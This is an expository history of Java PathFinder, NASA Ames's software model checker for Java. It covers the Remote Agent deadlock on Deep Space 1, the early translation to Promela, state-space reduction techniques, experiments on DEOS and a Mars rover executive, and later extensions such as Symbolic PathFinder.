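# Java PathFinder: NASA Ames's software model checker and its open-source community

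## Why NASA Ames built a model checker for Java (1997–1999)

Java PathFinder (JPF) is a tool that runs a Java program through its possible thread schedules and other choices, looking for deadlocks, data races and similar errors. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California wrote the first version in the late 1990s, and volunteers now maintain its successor as open-source software.

### Threads, schedules and model checking

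A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside other threads in the same program and shares memory with them. A scheduler decides when each thread runs and can suspend one between almost any two instructions to run another. Each possible order of the threads' steps is called an interleaving. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, the number of ways to pick which 10 of the 20 time slots go to the first thread (20!/(10! × 10!)). A third thread of the same length raises the count to about 5.5 trillion.

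Most of these orders are harmless, but a few may not be. If two threads access the same variable without coordinating, and at least one of them writes to it, the program has a data race, and its result can depend on which thread got there first. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The lock guards a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads must not interrupt with conflicting work. But locks can cause deadlock. If one thread holds lock A and waits for lock B while another holds B and waits for A, neither can continue. Deadlock can also occur when threads wait for each other's messages.

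Testing is poor at finding such errors because a test exercises only the interleaving that the scheduler happens to produce, and the scheduler may produce nearly the same one a thousand times in a row. Model checking searches the possible interleavings systematically. A state is all the information that determines what the program can do next. From the initial state, a model checker tries every step that some thread could take, records the resulting states, and continues from each new one until it reaches a state that violates a specified property or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the path that led there.

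Recording states saves a lot of work. If the two ten-step threads never affected each other, all 184,756 interleavings would pass through only 121 distinct states (11 positions in one thread times 11 in the other). But real threads do affect each other, and every extra thread, variable or input multiplies the number of states. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to using model checking on software.

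### Remote Agent before the flight

The Ames group's work on Java grew out of its work on Remote Agent, a Lisp program for controlling a spacecraft. Ames and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built this artificial intelligence controller for Deep Space 1, which was launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. Ground staff sent Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes a Planner that worked out the activities needed to reach the goals, an Executive that turned them into commands, and Livingstone, which watched for faults. The Executive ran many tasks at once, so it was a natural place to look for concurrency errors.

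In April and May 1997 the group examined part of it with SPIN, a model checker designed by Gerard Holzmann. SPIN reads models written in Promela, which resembles a small programming language with processes, shared variables and message channels. It could not read Lisp, so the researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela by hand, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They kept the operations on a table in which tasks lock the spacecraft properties they depend on, such as a camera being on, and dropped most of the rest. They then used SPIN to check that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked property unexpectedly fails, every task relying on it stops.

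Neither property held. The study found five errors. Four were true concurrency errors, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which code ran twice instead of once. In one of the four, a task could be interrupted just before it released a lock and then end with the lock still in place, because the programmers had protected everything except the release itself.

Writing the models took 12 person-weeks, while SPIN needed at most 20 seconds to check each one. In *Program Model Checking as a New Trend*, a later look back at the group's work, Havelund and Visser recall that deciding what to leave out was easier than understanding undocumented Lisp full of macros and expressing it in a much weaker language. They thought the same job might have taken a single day with automatic translation and with the programmer doing the checking, and this was the case for building JPF.

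### The deadlock in space

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. Early the next day, the ion engine failed to shut down as planned because the Executive had stopped issuing commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, gives the flight team's account. The engineers queried the Executive, halted the experiment, and by late Tuesday afternoon had traced the fault to a missing critical section. They wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had been tested too little and the bug was unlikely to recur. A six-hour run on Friday, with the bug still on board, met the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. Nicola Muscettola, an Ames computer scientist, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the team had run the program about 3,000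 times on Earth without seeing the bug.

Sources disagree about how far from Earth this happened. *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund and colleagues, 2002) gives 60,000 miles, which is only a quarter of the way to the Moon, while NASA's page on the software's award gives more than 60 million miles (96.5 million kilometres). The best evidence is the log that the deputy mission manager kept at the time, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999). It puts the craft 120 million kilometres away on 17 May, which agrees with the round-trip radio time it gives of over 13 minutes, and 122 million kilometres away two days later. The 60,000 figure is probably 60 million with three zeros missing.

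The bug had the same shape as one of the four from 1997. The steps below follow the Java model that Visser and colleagues published, which names the two threads Planner and Executive (the flight team located both threads inside the Executive). Every event has a counter, which goes up by one whenever a thread signals the event. Before going to sleep, the Planner compares the counter with the value it noted earlier, to make sure that nothing came in while it was busy:

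```
if (count == event1.count)       // nothing new?
    event1.wait_for_event();     // then sleep until a signal comes
```

Suppose both numbers stand at 4.

1. The Planner compares them. They match, so its next instruction is to wait.
2. Before the Planner executes that instruction, the scheduler switches to the Executive, which signals the event. The counter goes to 5, and the signal wakes every thread asleep on the event. There are none.
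3. The Planner resumes where it left off and goes to sleep, waiting for a signal already sent.
4. The Executive finishes its own work and waits for a signal from the Planner, which the Planner sends only after it wakes. Neither can move again.

The fix is to put the test and the wait inside one critical section, under a lock that the Executive also needs in order to signal, so that no signal can arrive between them. If the Executive signals before the test, the Planner reads a 5 and does not sleep, and if it signals after the Planner has gone to sleep, the Planner wakes. A waiting Java thread releases its lock as it falls asleep, so the Executive can still acquire it. According to Visser and colleagues, the code contained the same pattern in several other places, each with the critical section that was missing here.

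By Friday the flight team knew what had caused the failure. It gave the Ames verification group the Executive's source code and challenged the group to find the fault, to see how long formal methods would take. The group knew only that the failure involved a handshake between the Planner and the Executive. Half of the group read the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. The other half received these lines on Saturday without hints, and by Sunday morning had written a small abstract model in Java. The translator, which later papers call JPF1, translated the model into Promela, and SPIN reported the deadlock.

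People in both halves had already noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error while reviewing the code, and Havelund and colleagues say that this did much to narrow the search. People then translated the Lisp into Java by hand, the kind of work JPF1 was supposed to remove. JPF1 and SPIN then demonstrated the suspected deadlock by finding a specific schedule that led to it in the model. The 1997 study could not have caught the bug because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that study ended.

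### How JPF1 translated Java

In *Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder*, Havelund and Pressburger (1999) wanted programmers to check their own code as part of daily work, without a specialist rewriting it in another notation. The tool's name refers both to the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, whose software bugs caused repeated reboots, and to the tool's job of finding the paths through a Java program that lead to errors. NASA wrote mostly C, so the group had to justify choosing Java. Havelund and Visser explain that the group wanted an object-oriented language with many users, which ruled out C and Lisp, and considered C++ too complicated to analyse.

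JPF1 translated each Java thread into a Promela process. Objects were harder to translate because a Java program creates them as it runs, and Promela cannot allocate memory on demand. JPF1 therefore gave each class a fixed-size array of records, with one record for each object the program might create. Creating an object meant taking the next free record. A reference to an object was a single integer, 100 times the number of the class plus the position in the array, so 702 stood for the object at position 2 of class 7. An extra field in each record held the number of the thread that had locked the object. Methods became macros, blocks of text copied into the model at every call. To handle exceptions, Holzmann added an option to SPIN that made the innermost handler act first, as in Java.

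Programmers stated properties by adding assertions to the Java code. An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches it. SPIN checked for deadlocks by default.

### Seeded bugs and a chess server

Havelund and Pressburger tried the translator on a bounded buffer, a standard exercise in concurrent programming. One thread puts six items into a buffer with three slots and then signals that it is finished, while another thread takes the items out. Two assertions checked that the second thread received exactly six items and that they were the right ones. They then planted 21 errors in the buffer, one at a time. They checked each faulty version with JPF1 and SPIN, and also ran it 30 to 100 times on two ordinary Java virtual machines (JVMs), the programs that execute compiled Java.

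SPIN caught all 21, usually in under half a second. On the newer JVM, whose scheduling varied from run to run, 11 of the 21 failed to show up in at least some runs. The older one scheduled threads almost identically every time, so an error showed up either always or never, and six never did. A few of the planted errors give the flavour:

| Planted error | Runs that exposed it, newer JVM | Runs that exposed it, older JVM |
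|---|---|---|
| First item goes into the wrong slot | 100% | 100% |
| Producer waits at two items, not three | 65% | 0% |
| Consumer gives up once the producer finishes, even with items left | 3% | 0% |
| Buffer wakes one waiting thread where it should wake all | 2% | 100% |

The last planted change was not an error while the program had a single consumer, because waking one thread then works as well as waking all of them. The same was true of one other planted change. SPIN reported these deadlocks only after the researchers added a second consumer, and it needed 8 minutes and 2.4 million states to find the one in the table. A model checker covers every schedule of the program it receives, including the small test environment around it, but it does not cover other programs or environments. The buffer was also a toy example, chosen mainly to illustrate the translation, but the experiment is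 still a convincing comparison between model checking and repeated running.

*Practical Application of Model Checking in Software Verification*, by Havelund and Skakkebaek, describes a harder test, using a program that was not written as a test case. A Stanford student had written it as a server for playing Chinese Chess over the internet. It had 16 classes and about 1,400 lines, including the client side, and it deadlocked so often in use that the student later rewrote it.

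Even this was far too big for SPIN, so the researchers cut it down by hand. They removed the chess and replaced some conditions with an arbitrary choice between true and false. That replacement adds behaviours the real program may lack, so a reported bug may be false, but a clean result still applies to the real program. Mostly, though, they deleted behaviour, keeping only two game boards, two connections and three messages. A bug found after such deletions is real, but a clean result proves little about the original program.

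From reading the code, they had suspected a deadlock among three threads. SPIN confirmed it and then found a simpler one that needed only two. A thread serving a game board locks its list of players while it handles their messages. Some messages go into a shared queue, and if the queue is full, the thread waits for room while keeping the list locked. If the thread that empties the queue is then trying to broadcast to the same players, it has to wait for the list, so the queue stays full and neither thread can continue.

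The work took a month, whereas Havelund and Visser had imagined a single day for Remote Agent. Part of that month went into extending JPF1 and learning the code. But cutting the code down took skill and was guided by a prior suspicion, and a programmer with no training in model checking could hardly have done it. The server's author believed that more deadlocks remained. The researchers doubted this but had not checked the rest of the code.

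### Why the group gave up translation

JPF1 covered a good part of Java 1.0, including threads, inheritance and exceptions. It left out strings, floating-point numbers, method overriding and recursion, among other things. Some of these omissions were only unfinished work, but others came from the translation to Promela. Promela has no floating-point numbers, and a recursive method cannot become a macro because expanding it would never end.

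The size of the arrays also limited how many objects a program could create, including threads, which are objects in Java. A user who needed more had to raise the limit by hand, and every unused record wasted memory. The resulting Promela code was so large that the C code SPIN generated from it sometimes crashed the compiler, as Havelund and Skakkebaek found with the chess server.

Havelund and Visser consider perhaps the most important gap to be the class library, the large collection of ready-made code that nearly every Java program calls. Translating it would have made the models too large, and writing simplified stand-ins would have taken an enormous amount of work. Translation was often impossible anyway, because JPF1 needed source code and libraries commonly come only as bytecode, the compiled instructions that a JVM executes. A listing from the period, *Java PathFinder*, lists six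 users of the tool, all at one site.

Checking the bytecode directly would remove the need for source code and allow the model checker to cover libraries. Havelund and Visser say the group had hardly considered this at the start, probably because each line of Java becomes several bytecode instructions, which gives threads more places to interleave. That concern turned out to be exaggerated, and the group's next model checker was its own Java virtual machine.

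## A Java virtual machine that can backtrack (2000–2003)

The rebuilt JPF executed bytecode in its own Java virtual machine, which could return a program to an earlier state and try a different execution path. A version that handled only integers took three person-months to write, and the system the group described in 2002 took about 15. Writing it in Java made it slower than a C version would have been, but the developers believed this choice saved months of work.

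### The case for checking code

In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser and colleagues argued for checking code as well as designs. Many researchers thought model checking belonged at the design stage, where errors are cheapest to fix and there is less detail to search. Visser and colleagues agreed that complex algorithms, such as communication protocols, should probably be checked at that stage. But many deadlocks and races are slips in the code, like Remote Agent's missing critical section, and designs are rarely detailed enough to contain them. Some teams, including Remote Agent's, also build a system as a series of prototypes. A tool for a standard language can also draw on far more programs and users than a tool for a special notation.

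One objection to model checking code is that it has too much detail. Model checking was already successful with computer chips, but Lowry explains in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* why software is harder. Chip layouts are regular, and wiring costs discourage distant parts from interacting. Software has neither of these constraints, and its state includes everything the program keeps in memory. Visser and colleagues did not expect model checking on its own to work for programs of much more than 10,000 lines. They wanted to combine it with other kinds of analysis, and to look for errors as well as proofs, since methods that miss some errors can still find others.

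### The search loop

When several threads are ready to run, an ordinary JVM picks one and keeps no record of the alternatives. JPF works through all of them:

1. Execute instructions until there is a choice, either of which thread runs next or of a data value.
2. Compare the resulting state with the states already stored.
3. If it is new, store it and take the first alternative.
4. If it is already stored, or if no untried alternatives remain, restore the most recent state that still has one and take that.

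The search ends when JPF finds a violation or has nothing left to try. Artho, Pařízek and colleagues explain in *JPF*, a later overview of the tool, that JPF runs a sequence of instructions involving no choice as a single step, so the number of states depends on the choices and not directly on the length of the program.

Data choices come from special calls that the user adds to the code. For example, `Verify.randomBool()` stands for an unknown true-or-false input. JPF continues with one value, and later backtracks to the call and continues with the other.

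### From 20 states a second to 10,000

JPF can recognize a state only if it has stored it, and the state of a Java program is large. It includes the fields and locks of every object and class, and for each thread a stack of frames, one for every method call in progress. At first the group stored each state in full. About 50,000 states, at roughly 10 kilobytes each, filled the 512 MB of memory on a workstation of the time, and JPF processed only about 20 states a second. Ordinary JVMs would not have helped, because their designers had optimized them for speed in ways that make the memory hard to encode compactly.

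The group adapted a solution from SPIN. JPF keeps one table of the distinct frames it has encountered, another of the distinct sets of field values, and another for locks. A state is then a list of positions in these tables. If the list is 4, 9, 2, 7 and a thread changes one local variable, only that thread's frame is different, so JPF adds the new frame to its table, say at position 10, and the new state is 4, 10, 2, 7. Comparing two states means comparing two short lists of integers. With this change, 512 MB could hold millions of states, and the speed rose to between 500 and 1,500 states a second.

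Backtracking was still slow because JPF kept a full copy of every state on the current path, so the group replaced these copies with the lists as well. To restore a state, JPF looks up the numbers in the tables and retrieves the parts, and it can skip those that have not changed. Memory use fell to a quarter, and the speed reached 6,000 to 10,000 states a second, at least 300 times the original rate. SPIN was still at least ten times faster, but Visser and colleagues accepted this in exchange for a modular tool that other people could understand and extend.

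### Recognizing equal states

Two program states can be equivalent even if they look different in memory. If two threads each create an object, the object created first takes the first free place in memory. The two possible orders therefore produce states that differ only in where the objects are stored, and a simple comparison would treat these states as distinct. Removing such duplicates is called symmetry reduction.

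JPF does this by giving each object a place that does not depend on the order of events. It identifies an object by the instruction that created it and by how many times that instruction has run on the current path. An object created again after backtracking therefore gets the same place as before. The method fails when two threads run the same creating instruction, because the count depends on which thread ran it first. Identifying objects by thread as well would fix this, but the group left that out to save time on each state.

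Garbage collection, the removal of objects that the program can no longer reach, serves a similar purpose. Visser and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "0" forever. Every print creates a new buffer in memory, so without garbage collection every state is new and the search never ends. With garbage collection, JPF prints "0" twice, finds that it has already visited the state, and stops.

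Partial-order reduction avoids creating many of the duplicates. If a step in one thread cannot affect the other threads, JPF tries only one order instead of trying the step both before and after theirs. The group used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to find such steps.

Visser and colleagues measured both reductions on a program with two threads. Each thread sets a local variable, creates an object of its own and sets the variable again, so neither affects the other. These are the numbers of states that JPF explored:

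| | No partial-order reduction | Partial-order reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry reduction | 258 | 68 |
| Symmetry reduction | 105 | 38 |

The two methods overlap, but each removes some states that the other leaves. On bigger programs, partial-order reduction cut some runs from hours to minutes, and the group doubted that model checking of programs would be practical without it.

### Abstraction and false alarms

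Neither reduction helps with a counter that goes up forever, like the event counters in Remote Agent, because every new value is a genuinely new state. Predicate abstraction replaces such a variable with the answer to a yes-or-no question about it. Suppose the only thing that matters about `x` is whether it is 0. The user declares a Boolean variable `B` for this, and a companion tool rewrites the program with the help of an automated theorem prover. The statement `x++`, which adds one to `x`, becomes:

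```
if (B) B = false;                // x was 0, so it is now 1
else B = Verify.randomBool();    // x was perhaps -1, perhaps not
```

Like the arbitrary choices in the chess server model, this adds behaviour that the original program lacks. If `x` was 5, it cannot become 0 in the next step, but JPF will also explore the case in which it does. It may then report a spurious error, which is a false alarm that depends on this impossible case.

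To get around this, JPF has a mode that follows only paths without arbitrary choices. Any such path also exists in the original program, so an error on it is real. If this search finds nothing, the user can search the remaining paths and replay any reported error on the original program. If the replay departs from the reported path, the error is spurious, and the difference indicates what the abstraction left out.

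Lowry estimates that these techniques together raised the amount of code one person could analyse in a day from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. The paper does not explain how the group counted.

### Pointing the search at suspect threads

It also helps to know beforehand which threads look suspicious. Havelund's *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs* describes two algorithms in JPF that examine a single run for signs of errors that could happen in other runs.

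Eraser, a tool from researchers at Compaq, looks for data races. For each shared variable it keeps a lock set, the locks held at every access so far. If one thread uses the variable while holding locks A and B, and another while holding B and C, the set shrinks to B, which seems to be the lock that protects the variable. If a third thread then writes to the variable while holding only C, the set becomes empty and Eraser issues a warning. It doesn't warn while a thread is still setting up a variable, or if other threads only read the variable afterwards.

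Havelund's own algorithm, GoodLock, looked for deadlocks. For each thread it built a lock tree, a record of which locks the thread took while holding others. It then compared the trees in pairs and warned if two threads took the same two locks in opposite orders, unless both first took a third lock that prevented them from doing so at the same time. GoodLock found only deadlocks between two threads, and it did not look for threads waiting for each other's signals, as happened in the failure in space.

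One of Havelund's examples shows why a programmer might want both Eraser and GoodLock. Two threads share two number objects. One thread adds the second number to the first, while the other adds the first to the second. Each locks the number it changes but not the one it reads, so Eraser reports a race. The natural repair is to lock the other number too, which removes the race. But each thread can then lock the number it changes and wait forever for the other number, and GoodLock reports this conflict.

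Warnings can be false alarms, so JPF uses them to narrow the search. It starts with the group of threads that caused the warnings, then keeps adding any thread that started one in the group or that writes to an object the group reads, until there are none left to add. The model checker then runs only these threads and looks for a schedule that leads to an actual failure.

Havelund tested the combination on a Java model of the Remote Agent error, enlarged with 40 extra threads of 10,000 states each, for a total of more than 10¹⁶⁰ states (10,000⁴⁰). Visser and colleagues give 10⁶⁰ for what seems to be the same experiment, probably with a digit missing. Eraser immediately detected that the Planner read the event counter without holding its lock. JPF then searched only the schedules of the Planner and the Executive and found the deadlock, all within 25 seconds.

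This is less impressive than it sounds, because JPF set aside 40 threads unrelated to the error instead of searching all 10¹⁶⁰ states. The remaining model was small, and people had written it around code they already suspected. Havelund says it was not a full-size program. Still, Eraser identified the faulty line of the model unaided, whereas remembering a similar bug had helped the team in 1999.

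### The DEOS operating system

DEOS is a real-time operating system that Honeywell developed for business aircraft. Its developers had read the code and found a subtle error in time partitioning (the division of processor time among threads) that testing had missed. They gave the Ames group about 1,000 lines of C++ that contained the error, without saying what it was, to see whether a model checker could find it. The group first translated the code into Promela by hand, and SPIN found the error.

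The group then used DEOS to test JPF. The C++ code was translated into Java by hand, which was easy because it used few features that Java lacks. Including a simulated environment for it to run in, the program was 1,443 lines long, the largest that JPF had been used on at the time. One of the DEOS developers wrote a 75-line assertion to detect the error. JPF ran for hours without finding it, but found it almost immediately once the group switched on partial-order reduction. Everyone involved already knew what the error was, so this only tested whether JPF could reach it.

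Groce and Visser later used DEOS to compare search orders in *Heuristic Model Checking for Java Programs*. JPF normally searches depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before backtracking. They added heuristics, rules that choose which state to explore next, including one that favours states the program reached by taking a branch for the first time. With this rule, JPF found the error in 60 seconds. Plain depth-first search ran out of memory, as did breadth-first search, which explores all the short paths before the longer ones. Depth-first search with a limit on path length found the error, but took from 3 minutes to almost 2 hours, depending on the limit. The path to the error, which a programmer has to read to understand the bug, was also much longer, at 455 to 3,997 steps compared with 136 for the heuristic.

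The best heuristic depends on the program. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise, each thread needs two resources that it shares with its neighbours. The program has almost no branches, so the branch rule did not help. A search using it ran out of memory with 8 philosophers, as the plain searches did. A rule that switches between threads as often as possible found a deadlock among 64 philosophers in 59 seconds, but only by keeping at most five states waiting for exploration and discarding the rest, so a search like this can miss errors.

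### Four teams and a Mars rover

It was still unclear whether people could use JPF on a program they had not written, and whether it would serve them better than testing. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment on both questions. The program was the Executive of K9, an experimental rover at Ames. The Executive carries out plans, which are lists of actions with conditions and time limits. The organizers translated its core from C++ into 7,300 lines of Java.

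Four two-person teams each used a different method: ordinary testing, runtime analysis (with tools including Eraser and a deadlock detector like GoodLock), model checking with JPF, and static analysis. The static analysis team worked on a C version with different bugs, so its results are not comparable with the others. After three days of training, the teams received three successive versions of the program and had 16 hours for each. They reported every hour on how they had spent their time, and could ask the organizers questions only through a mailing list.

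The organizers planted bugs that the rover's developers had once made and fixed, taken from the project's change records. They extracted 12, but used one in training, and another turned out to be in code that the program could not reach. That left 10, and each version contained seven: two deadlocks, a data race and four errors in carrying out plans. The paper describes how the teams did on these concurrency errors:

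| Planted error | Testing | Runtime analysis | JPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found early | Found early |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found in the last version |

The runtime tools could not detect the most complex deadlock because it involved threads waiting for signals. The runtime analysis team did best on plan errors, though often by comparing printed output with what the plan required, much as the testers did. The testers missed two errors that only badly formed plans would trigger, even though they had set out to write such plans. Testing did worse than model checking in every category, which surprised Brat and colleagues.

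JPF was hard to use, however. To keep the number of states down, the organizers had supplied an abstraction that replaced every check on time with an arbitrary choice. The JPF team found an error immediately, then spent hours working out that the reported path was spurious, although a related error did exist. They replaced the abstraction with a more realistic one that could miss errors but gave fewer false alarms. They lost more time to mistakes in the material they had received, and JPF was so slow on a program of this size that they kept it running almost constantly while they did other things. The later versions needed less preparation and produced fewer spurious errors.

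With only two people per method, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the tools from those of the people using them, and Brat and colleagues say that the results do not generalize. Both members of the JPF team were students who worked on model checking, and one had helped to develop the tool. The organizers also included developers of JPF and of one of the runtime tools. The comparison leaves out 18 reports of bugs that nobody had planted, because the organizers could not tell how many distinct bugs they represented. The testing and runtime analysis teams made many of these reports. The JPF team made only two, and another team also found each of those bugs. The result for concurrency errors is still believable, because it agrees with what each method can detect in principle.

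The experiment led the group to combine the methods. JPF then generated every plan structure up to a given size, along with the conditions each plan should satisfy, and a runtime monitor checked whether the rover carried out the plans correctly.

### Recognition and limits

JPF won NASA's "Turning Goals Into Reality" award for engineering innovation in 2003. It had gone to its first outside testers in June 2001, and Honeywell had set up its own group to analyse future versions of DEOS, building on the Ames work. NASA reported more than 100 JPF installations worldwide in its account of the award. It also said that JPF had found the DEOS error after conventional testing missed it, but did not mention that Honeywell's developers had found the error first.

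At the time, Visser and colleagues routinely analysed programs of 1,000 to 5,000 lines, and they thought it naive to expect model checking to handle 100,000. They warned that line count is a rough guide, since a short program can have a huge number of states. JPF also needs a closed system, meaning the program together with something that supplies all its inputs. Testing needs one too, but for model checking somebody has to write an environment that covers the inputs that matter without creating too many states.

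Another gap is native code, the operating-system-specific code that some Java methods call, for example to read files, use a network or draw windows. It is not bytecode, so JPF cannot follow what it does or undo its effects when backtracking. If a native method only computes a result, a small wrapper can pass the call to the ordinary JVM underneath, but JPF will not detect an error inside the method unless it leads to one in the Java code.

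Even when the whole program is bytecode and the search finishes without finding a violation, the program may still contain one. A verification tool is sound if it never misses a violation of the property it checks, and Artho and colleagues say that JPF's default settings fall slightly short of this. One reason is hashing, which reduces a state to a short number for quick comparison. Two different states can have the same number, and the search then skips the second as already seen. Partial-order reduction can also leave out an order of steps that matters. Artho and colleagues say that JPF misses very few violations in practice, and users can choose an exhaustive search, though it is sometimes much slower.

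## Extensions, symbolic execution and descendant tools (2003 onward)

In 2003 the developers gave JPF the modular architecture it still has. Other researchers could then add new kinds of analysis as plug-ins, usually without editing the model checker.

### Where new code attaches

An extension can attach to JPF in several places. A listener is a plug-in that JPF notifies of events, such as a method call or the discovery of a new state. It can check a property, collect statistics or change the course of the run. A choice generator lists the alternatives to try at a given point, such as the threads that could run next or the possible values of an input. An instruction factory supplies the code that carries out each bytecode instruction, so an extension can redefine what addition or a conditional jump does.

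JPF cannot interpret native code, so it replaces library classes that depend on such code with model classes written in Java. If a model class still needs something from outside, it calls a native peer, which runs on the host JVM and passes the result back into the program's state. For example, when a program prints "Hello, World!", JPF interprets most of the library's printing code as usual and uses a native peer only to convert characters to bytes.

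Model classes take a lot of work to write. Each must provide every public method of the original that the program needs, and developers often have to replace closely related classes as a group. If a model class behaves differently from the original, JPF may report false errors or miss real ones. Artho and colleagues count 190 native methods in the base module of Java 11 alone, and JPF supports only the most commonly used ones.

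*State Extensions for Java PathFinder*, by Gvero, Gligoric and colleagues, describes four additions from universities in Belgrade, Illinois and Texas. One is the annotation `@UntrackedField`, which exempts a field from backtracking so that a program can count events across all paths. Backtracking resets an ordinary counter, so it counts only the events on one path. The JPF developers adopted the annotation.

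Another addition, Undo Backtracking, records the program's changes to fields and reverses them instead of storing and restoring the whole state. It made JPF between 1.4 and 6.6 times as fast on ten data structures, but worked only for single-threaded programs. JPF's modular design let the researchers replace the code for storing and restoring states, but they still had to edit JPF's interpreter to observe each write to a field.

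### Bit flips and polluting tests

Radiation or faulty hardware can flip a bit in a computer's memory. JPF now includes a small tool for testing how a program copes with this. The user marks a variable:

```
public static void foo(@BitFlip int n) {
    System.out.println(n);
}
```

When the program calls `foo(0)`, a listener registers a choice generator with 32 alternatives, one for each bit of a Java `int`. JPF flips the first bit and runs the method, then backtracks and flips the second, and so on. The program prints the powers of two in order, starting with 1, 2 and 4, and finally −2,147,483,648, because setting the last bit makes the number negative.

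Two of 32 bits can be flipped in 496 combinations (32 × 31 / 2). JPF cannot register two choice generators at the same point, so the tool numbers the combinations from 0 to 495, lets one generator choose a number, and calculates the two bits from it. Artho and colleagues tried the tool on two error-detecting codes, the CRC checksum and the check digit in book numbers (ISBNs). Both detected every one-bit flip but not every two-bit flip, as expected.

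Another small tool detects polluting tests, which change data shared with other tests and may cause later ones to fail. It compares the program state before and after each test, using state-comparison code that JPF already had. The tool took about 200 lines of code and detected 26 polluting tests in 13 Java projects.

### Symbols in place of inputs

JPF can try 32 bit flips one by one, but an unknown `int` has more than 4 billion possible values. Symbolic execution, a technique from the 1970s, avoids trying them separately by running the program on symbols that stand for any value. Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008), in *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, illustrate it with code for the difference between two numbers:

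```
if (x > y) result = x - y;
else       result = y - x;
assert (result > 0);
```

An ordinary test with `x` = 2 and `y` = 1 follows one path and passes. Symbolic execution starts with the symbols X and Y and follows both outcomes of every condition. For each path it builds a path condition, which lists what must be true of the inputs for the program to go that way. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then either finds an input or rules the path out:

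| Branch taken | Assertion | Path condition | Example input |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > y` | Holds | X > Y and X − Y > 0 | X = 2, Y = 1 |
| `x > y` | Fails | X > Y and X − Y ≤ 0 | None, path ruled out |
| `else` | Holds | X ≤ Y and Y − X > 0 | X = 1, Y = 2 |
| `else` | Fails | X ≤ Y and Y − X ≤ 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 |

The last row shows a bug because the difference is 0 when the numbers are equal. The three inputs also make a small test suite that covers every possible path.

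The case in the second row is impossible in ordinary arithmetic but possible in Java, where an `int` wraps around when it gets too large. If `x` is 2,147,483,647 and `y` is −1, then `x - y` is −2,147,483,648 and the assertion fails. A solver finds this error only if it models how the computer stores numbers.

### Lists of unknown shape

Many Java methods take lists or trees as inputs, and a symbol for a number is no help with these. The solution that Khurshid, Păsăreanu and Visser proposed in *Generalized Symbolic Execution for Model Checking and Testing* in 2003 is lazy initialization. The input starts as a single object with all its fields undecided. When the program first reads a field that refers to another object, JPF tries three kinds of value:

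- null, meaning no object
- a new object, with its own fields undecided
- any object of the right type that it has already created in this way

Their example is a method that swaps the first two nodes of a linked list if they are in the wrong order. It first reads the `next` field of the first node:

1. If `next` is null, the list has one node and the method returns. This is one case.
2. If `next` refers back to the first node, the method compares a number with itself and returns. This is also one case.
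3. If `next` is a new node, the method compares two unknown numbers. If they are in order, it returns, which makes a third case.
4. If they are out of order, the swap reads the `next` field of the second node. That field can be null, a new node, the first node or the second node, which adds four cases.

The seven cases cover every list, whatever its length, because the method never reads the fields of a third node. If the user specifies that lists must not loop back on themselves, that rules out three cases. When Khurshid and colleagues removed the method's null check, JPF reported that the method crashed on a one-node list.

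Because JPF performs the search, it can combine symbolic data with thread schedules. Khurshid and colleagues tried this on a deliberately faulty sorting program that starts one thread for each pair of neighbouring nodes and limits how many swaps each thread may make. JPF was not given a list length, and in 11 seconds it found a failure with three numbers, X > Y > Z. The first thread uses its only swap to put Y before X. The second then swaps X with Z, leaving the list as Y, Z, X. Y and Z are now in the wrong order, and the first thread has no swaps left to fix them.

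They also generated tests for an altitude switch from flight control software, an 1,800-line program that reads a series of altitude messages. Symbolic execution covered every condition in the code in 22 minutes. For comparison, they ran JPF without symbolic execution on series of three messages, with altitudes from 0 to 20,000 feet, which gives about 8 trillion combinations. JPF ran out of memory with about a third of the conditions uncovered.

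Visser, Păsăreanu and Khurshid (2004), in *Test Input Generation with Java PathFinder*, studied a harder structure, the self-balancing tree behind Java's `TreeMap` class. They compared three ways to generate tests that cover the branches in its main methods: plain model checking, a black-box method that generated all inputs up to a fixed size without using the code under test, and a white-box method that used that code to decide which inputs to build. ACM SIGSOFT's *ISSTA 2018* (2018) lists the paper as the winner of that conference's Retrospective Impact Paper Award.

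A follow-up by Visser, Păsăreanu and Pelanek generated sequences of method calls and used JPF's state matching to discard redundant ones. On four container classes, the best of its advanced techniques covered as many blocks of code as random testing did. It also covered more combinations of conditions, which is a stricter measure.

### Symbolic PathFinder

The 2003 version rewrote the program's source code, replacing integers with expression objects and arithmetic with method calls. Someone had to work out which variables to convert. Symbolic PathFinder, which Păsăreanu and colleagues described in 2008, leaves the program unchanged and changes the meaning of the bytecode instructions.

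Symbolic PathFinder does this through an instruction factory. JPF can attach extra information, called an attribute, to any value in the program, and Symbolic PathFinder uses attributes to hold symbols. Its version of the addition instruction first checks whether either number has a symbol attached. If neither does, it adds the numbers as usual. Otherwise it stores a dummy result of 0 and attaches an expression such as X + Y, which later instructions use instead of the 0.

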